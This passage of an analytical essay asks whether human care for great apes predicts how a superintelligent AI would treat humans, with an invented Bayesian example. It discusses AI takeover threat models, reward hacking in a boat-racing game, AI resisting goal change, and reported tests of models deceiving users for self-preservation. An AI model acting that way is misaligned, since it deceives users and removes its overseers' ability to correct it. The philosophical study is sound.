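Most of the evidence is against the strongest claim, which is that when moral concern widens, institutions follow reliably and in time to help those it extends to. Borneo was losing thousands of orangutans a year while campaigners celebrated a parliamentary motion in Spain, and half of the chimpanzees that NIH left at Alamogordo died before anyone tried to move them.

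A weaker being is safe only if the strongest claim is true. People who use apes to make a point about power often give evidence for one of these claims and draw a conclusion about another. Jane Goodall's career shows that concern is possible, but not that it usually outweighs other interests. Equally, the loss of a forest doesn't show that nobody cared about the animals in it.

### Generalising from one species

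A single case can refute a claim about all dominant agents. Humans show that a powerful species can care about the powerless, and that an intelligent species can still fail to protect them. But one species cannot show how common either outcome is.

Many of the cases in the record influenced one another, even though they come from courts and parliaments on several continents. The Great Ape Project lobbied New Zealand's parliament, Spanish deputies voted to support the same organisation, and Cecilia went to a sanctuary affiliated with it. American judges quoted each other's refusals. Much of the record therefore comes from one campaign and the replies to it, rather than from dozens of separate cases.

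Campaigners started with apes because apes were the easiest animals to defend, so the record probably overstates how much people do for weaker beings in general.

Another agent might also lack the sympathies that humans evolved. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reviews how evolution produces helpful behaviour. He includes the exchange of favours and the care for relatives that Singer starts from, and adds helping others to earn a good reputation. A gene for helping relatives can spread when

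relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

(Hendrycks states this condition backwards, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Groups whose members help each other may also outcompete groups whose members don't.

None of this explains why Americans pay to house old chimpanzees. The chimpanzees cannot return the favour, they are too distantly related for the formula to apply, and they do not make any human group stronger. Perhaps sympathy that evolved for children and companions also extends to animals that resemble them, and people then extend it further through argument. An agent without that sympathy would have to widen its moral circle through argument alone.

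Ape campaigners could also sue, vote and embarrass officials because humans disagree with one another. A dominant agent might instead be a single mind, or a million copies of one. If that mind cared about weaker beings, nobody would need to persuade the rest, but if it did not, there would be no dissenters like Jane Goodall to argue for them.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, helps to show how much these limits matter. The numbers below are invented and measure nothing. Suppose there are three hypotheses about dominant agents:

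- **Reliable widening.** They nearly always come to protect weaker beings, even at a real cost to themselves.
- **Widening when cheap.** They protect weaker beings when they lose little by it.
- **Rare widening.** They seldom protect weaker beings at all.

Someone with no opinion might give each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, then estimate how likely a record like the human one would be if each were true. Suppose they choose 0.1 for reliable widening, because a species that reliably protected others would probably have done more for wild apes by now. Suppose they also choose 0.5 for widening when it requires little sacrifice, and 0.2 for rare widening, because the sanctuaries and research bans would be surprising if widening were rare.

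Since the starting probabilities are equal, dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.8, gives updated probabilities of 0.125 for reliable widening, 0.625 for widening when it requires little sacrifice, and 0.25 for rare widening.

These figures apply only to agents that work as humans do. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that some other agent shares whatever makes humans widen their circle. If it does not, the record is irrelevant to it and each hypothesis stays at one third. The probability of reliable widening for that agent is then

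0.3 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.333 ≈ 0.27.

The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.42 for widening when it requires little sacrifice and 0.31 for rare widening. The human record more than halves the probability of reliable widening for agents like humans, but lowers it only from 0.33 to 0.27 for an agent that may be very different from us.

The table changes one input at a time. Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

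| Change to the example | Reliable widening | Widening when cheap | Rare widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| The other agent certainly does not share the human mechanism | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The chance that it does is 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| The record has a likelihood of 0.3 under reliable widening | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| The record counts as three independent cases, each with the same likelihoods | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
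| Agents unlike humans start at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of one third each | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Counting the record three times is a mistake if the cases influenced each other. It would raise the probability that agents like humans widen their moral circle when the sacrifice is small from 0.63 to 0.93, without any new evidence.

The last row shows the largest fall in reliable widening. That fall comes from an assumption about agents unlike humans, which evidence from the great ape campaigns cannot test. Much of the argument about artificial intelligence is about that assumption and how closely AI systems resemble people.

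### Whether intelligence brings moral goals

Singer expects reasoning to push any rational social being towards impartiality, even one in a remote galaxy. If he is right, every such being shares part of the human mechanism, and 0.3 is too low.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known reason for doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal, which is useful whatever the goal is. On this view, a machine could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

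Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. He thinks people find this strange because they judge by human minds, which are all alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. The same is true of all the judges, hunters and campaigners in the ape record.

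If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent will come to care about others. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that most intelligent agents would be indifferent, so we can't use it to choose a number to replace 0.3.

Some philosophers think morality itself closes this gap. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out an argument from Olle Häggström about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans:

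1. Some moral claims are objectively true, a view known as moral realism.
2. We can know which ones are true, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view known as moral internalism.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality favoured realism and 41% favoured internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

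He also argues that the conclusion is not reassuring even if all the premises are true. Some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can discuss ethics expertly without feeling motivated to act on it. Internalists say that such people do not really judge that killing is wrong and are only using the words. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that it had not meant what it said.

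This is a good reply to internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A realist could instead claim that anyone who fully understands another being's suffering will be moved by it. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly and still lack that kind of understanding. The human evidence doesn't help the realist much either, since most American adults believe that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, but few are vegetarian.

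Among humans, intelligence and morality may go together to some extent. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But Dung suspects that the link may not hold for AI. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets better at whatever earns a reward, and they can choose almost any reward. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of real-world problems regardless of which reward they chose. If it could, even a strong link between intelligence and morality in humans would be poor evidence for a similar link in AI.

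Hendrycks adds a premise that optimists often leave out, that the true morality must be good for humans. A powerful AI that wanted to maximise pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines. Singer accepts part of this, writing in *The logic of effective altruism* (2015) that replacing humans with other conscious, intelligent life "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He cares whether AI promotes the wellbeing of all sentient beings, not whether it is friendly to humans in particular.

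So an agent with the widest possible moral circle might still sacrifice some of the beings inside it. The Ebola vaccine trial raised a much milder version of this problem, because it used captive chimpanzees to benefit wild ones.

### Humans in the place of chimpanzees

Several people have used apes to predict what AI will do to humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the question of whether humans can stay in control of more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". Axios' *Elon Musk* reports Musk's warning that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats. Mountain gorillas, one of his examples, only partly fit the warning, because they have little forest left but their numbers are rising.

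In *Are We Their Chimps?* (2025), the online writer soycarts predicts that a sufficiently capable AI with broad knowledge will see humans as its precursors and identify with them, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. The writer also expects the AI to share memories with people through their conversations, and to want to preserve itself and therefore the humans it identifies with. But soycarts does not think this will happen without effort, and wants engineers to design for it.

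A commenter replied that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The writer pointed to Goodall, which drew the reply that intelligence was probably not the reason for her work, since top mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. According to soycarts, they don't because limited attention forces people to choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence would have room to care about much more.

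Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) offer some support for that reply in *Bounded Morality*. They argue that any agent with limited resources must trade off how many beings it considers against how carefully it works out the effects on each. More capacity would ease the trade-off. But they say that moral behaviour in AI also depends on how a system allocates its capacity, and an agent could use all its extra capacity for something other than humans. Spain's deputies, for example, were able to think about apes but still neglected them.

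Another commenter said that people care about chimpanzees but would happily trade away their welfare, numbers and freedom for other things. The same attitude in a superintelligence would be bad for humans. A third argued that identifying with humanity is neither sufficient nor necessary for kindness, since people who see themselves as human still harm other humans, and an AI could value beings it considered entirely separate from itself. Together these objections seem to refute the claim that an agent that identifies with humanity will therefore be benevolent, but identification might still help.

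A more specific version of the hope comes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, quoted in *soycarts's Shortform*. He suggests that humans feel empathy for animals because they model others with the same circuit they use for themselves. He thinks this is the most efficient way to model other minds, so AI might develop it too. But an agent can also use a model of another mind to deceive or hunt it.

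The economist Scott Sumner sees a wider pattern in which more intelligent agents become more ethical. This view predicts both that dominant agents will cooperate and that they will include humans. There is better evidence for cooperation, because incomes and lifespans have risen in societies that cooperate well. It is harder to show that the powerful reliably include weaker beings, partly because people measure progress by their own current standards. The treatment of chickens is a bad sign, since people know far more about them than they used to but still keep billions in factory farms. Rising wealth seems to have improved their treatment a little more than rising knowledge has.

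### What slight concern would be worth

Even if powerful agents widen their moral circle only when doing so takes a small share of their resources, that might be enough to protect humans from a very rich agent. The United States cares for its retired chimpanzees for a tiny fraction of what it spends on medical research. A superintelligence with the resources of many planets could leave the Earth alone by giving up a far smaller share of what it has.

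Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way, even if only a tiny amount. Many conservationists who want to preserve nature would still remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them. It might also grant people's wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world, or count every life form as a person and build a paradise for worms.

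The ape record gives some support to this argument. People who are fond of apes have put them on show, dressed them up for photographs and decided whether they may breed. Even the Podemos bill would have stopped captive apes from breeding, which may well be the kindest policy, though the apes had no say in it.

However, Hercules, Leo and Cecilia benefited a good deal from imperfect concern. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that humans can do only a few things to an ape, whereas a superintelligence could remake humans entirely, so small errors in what it cared about would matter much more. That seems right for an agent of unlimited power, but less clearly so for one only somewhat more powerful than humans.

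*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the survival of horses after the arrival of cars should not reassure us about AI. It points out that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The remaining horses survive because people like them, and fewer would survive if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper and more fun to ride. Rwanda's gorillas are in a similar position, because tourists pay for their protection and could spend the money elsewhere.

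Even a very wealthy AI could be unable to safely spare resources for others if it is in a close race with competitors. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to compete by using whichever AI systems are most effective, so systems that spend resources on humans may lose out to systems that don't. Buchanan and Powell similarly argue that people widen their moral circle when they feel secure.

### When the weaker party builds the stronger

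One of soycarts's critics objected that humans will build superintelligent AI, whereas nobody built humans. This may be the most important difference between the two cases, because AI developers have a chance to influence what their systems want, which apes never had with humans. Bostrom notes that if developers are competent enough to give a system a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. Evidence about how humans turned out would then matter much less.

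AI systems might also inherit concern from the people whose writing they learn from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis does not apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen also argues that these models lack the drives to survive and dominate that living things evolved to keep themselves alive, and that they take their goals from their users instead.

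If Heylighen is right about inheritance, 0.3 is too low for these systems. But human writing contains arguments for eating pigs as well as for freeing Tommy, so a system that learned human values faithfully might also learn to put its own kind first. His claim about drives is also open to doubt, because developers train language models further by reinforcement learning, which can give a system aims that are not in the text. One of soycarts's critics cites tests in which models deceived users whose requests conflicted with the models' own preservation.

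Being the designer is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because even complete control over a system's reward may not produce the behavior the designer wants. Hendrycks describes a system that engineers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and scored more than systems that went round the course in order.

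Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that humans would find it hard to give sensible instructions to a superintelligence, even one willing to obey, because it would be so far beyond them. Similarly, if ants had created humans, they could hardly have written a useful rule about motorways.

Once an agent exists, persuading it to change may be harder than persuading a person. Bostrom points out that almost any agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. Humans let their values drift, which is how Eugene Fahey could come to doubt his own court's decision. An AI that protected its goals might understand every argument that moved him and still refuse to change what it wanted.

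Unlike apes, humans can speak for themselves, and for now AI depends on them. But Hendrycks expects this to protect them only while they are useful, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He points out that humans are "far more closely related to cows than to AIs", and that humans would not want AI to treat them the way they treat cows.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests a reason for restraint that does not depend on usefulness or kinship. A superintelligence might expect to face an even more powerful successor, and treat humans well in the hope that the successor would treat it well. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity". It would work only if the successor knew how its predecessor had behaved and chose to follow the same rule. Humans could have applied this reasoning to apes since they first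 imagined superior machines or aliens, but there is little sign that it has influenced any law.

The paper lists seven other principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, with Van Belle's confidence in each. Van Belle gives low ratings to the ideas that beings with more sentience are more moral and that AI would favour humans as its makers. The principles with high ratings include protecting beings that might be sentient and putting the needs of one's own kind first. An agent that followed both would treat humans much as humans treat apes according to the cost view. Van Belle describes the ratings as subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports the principles.
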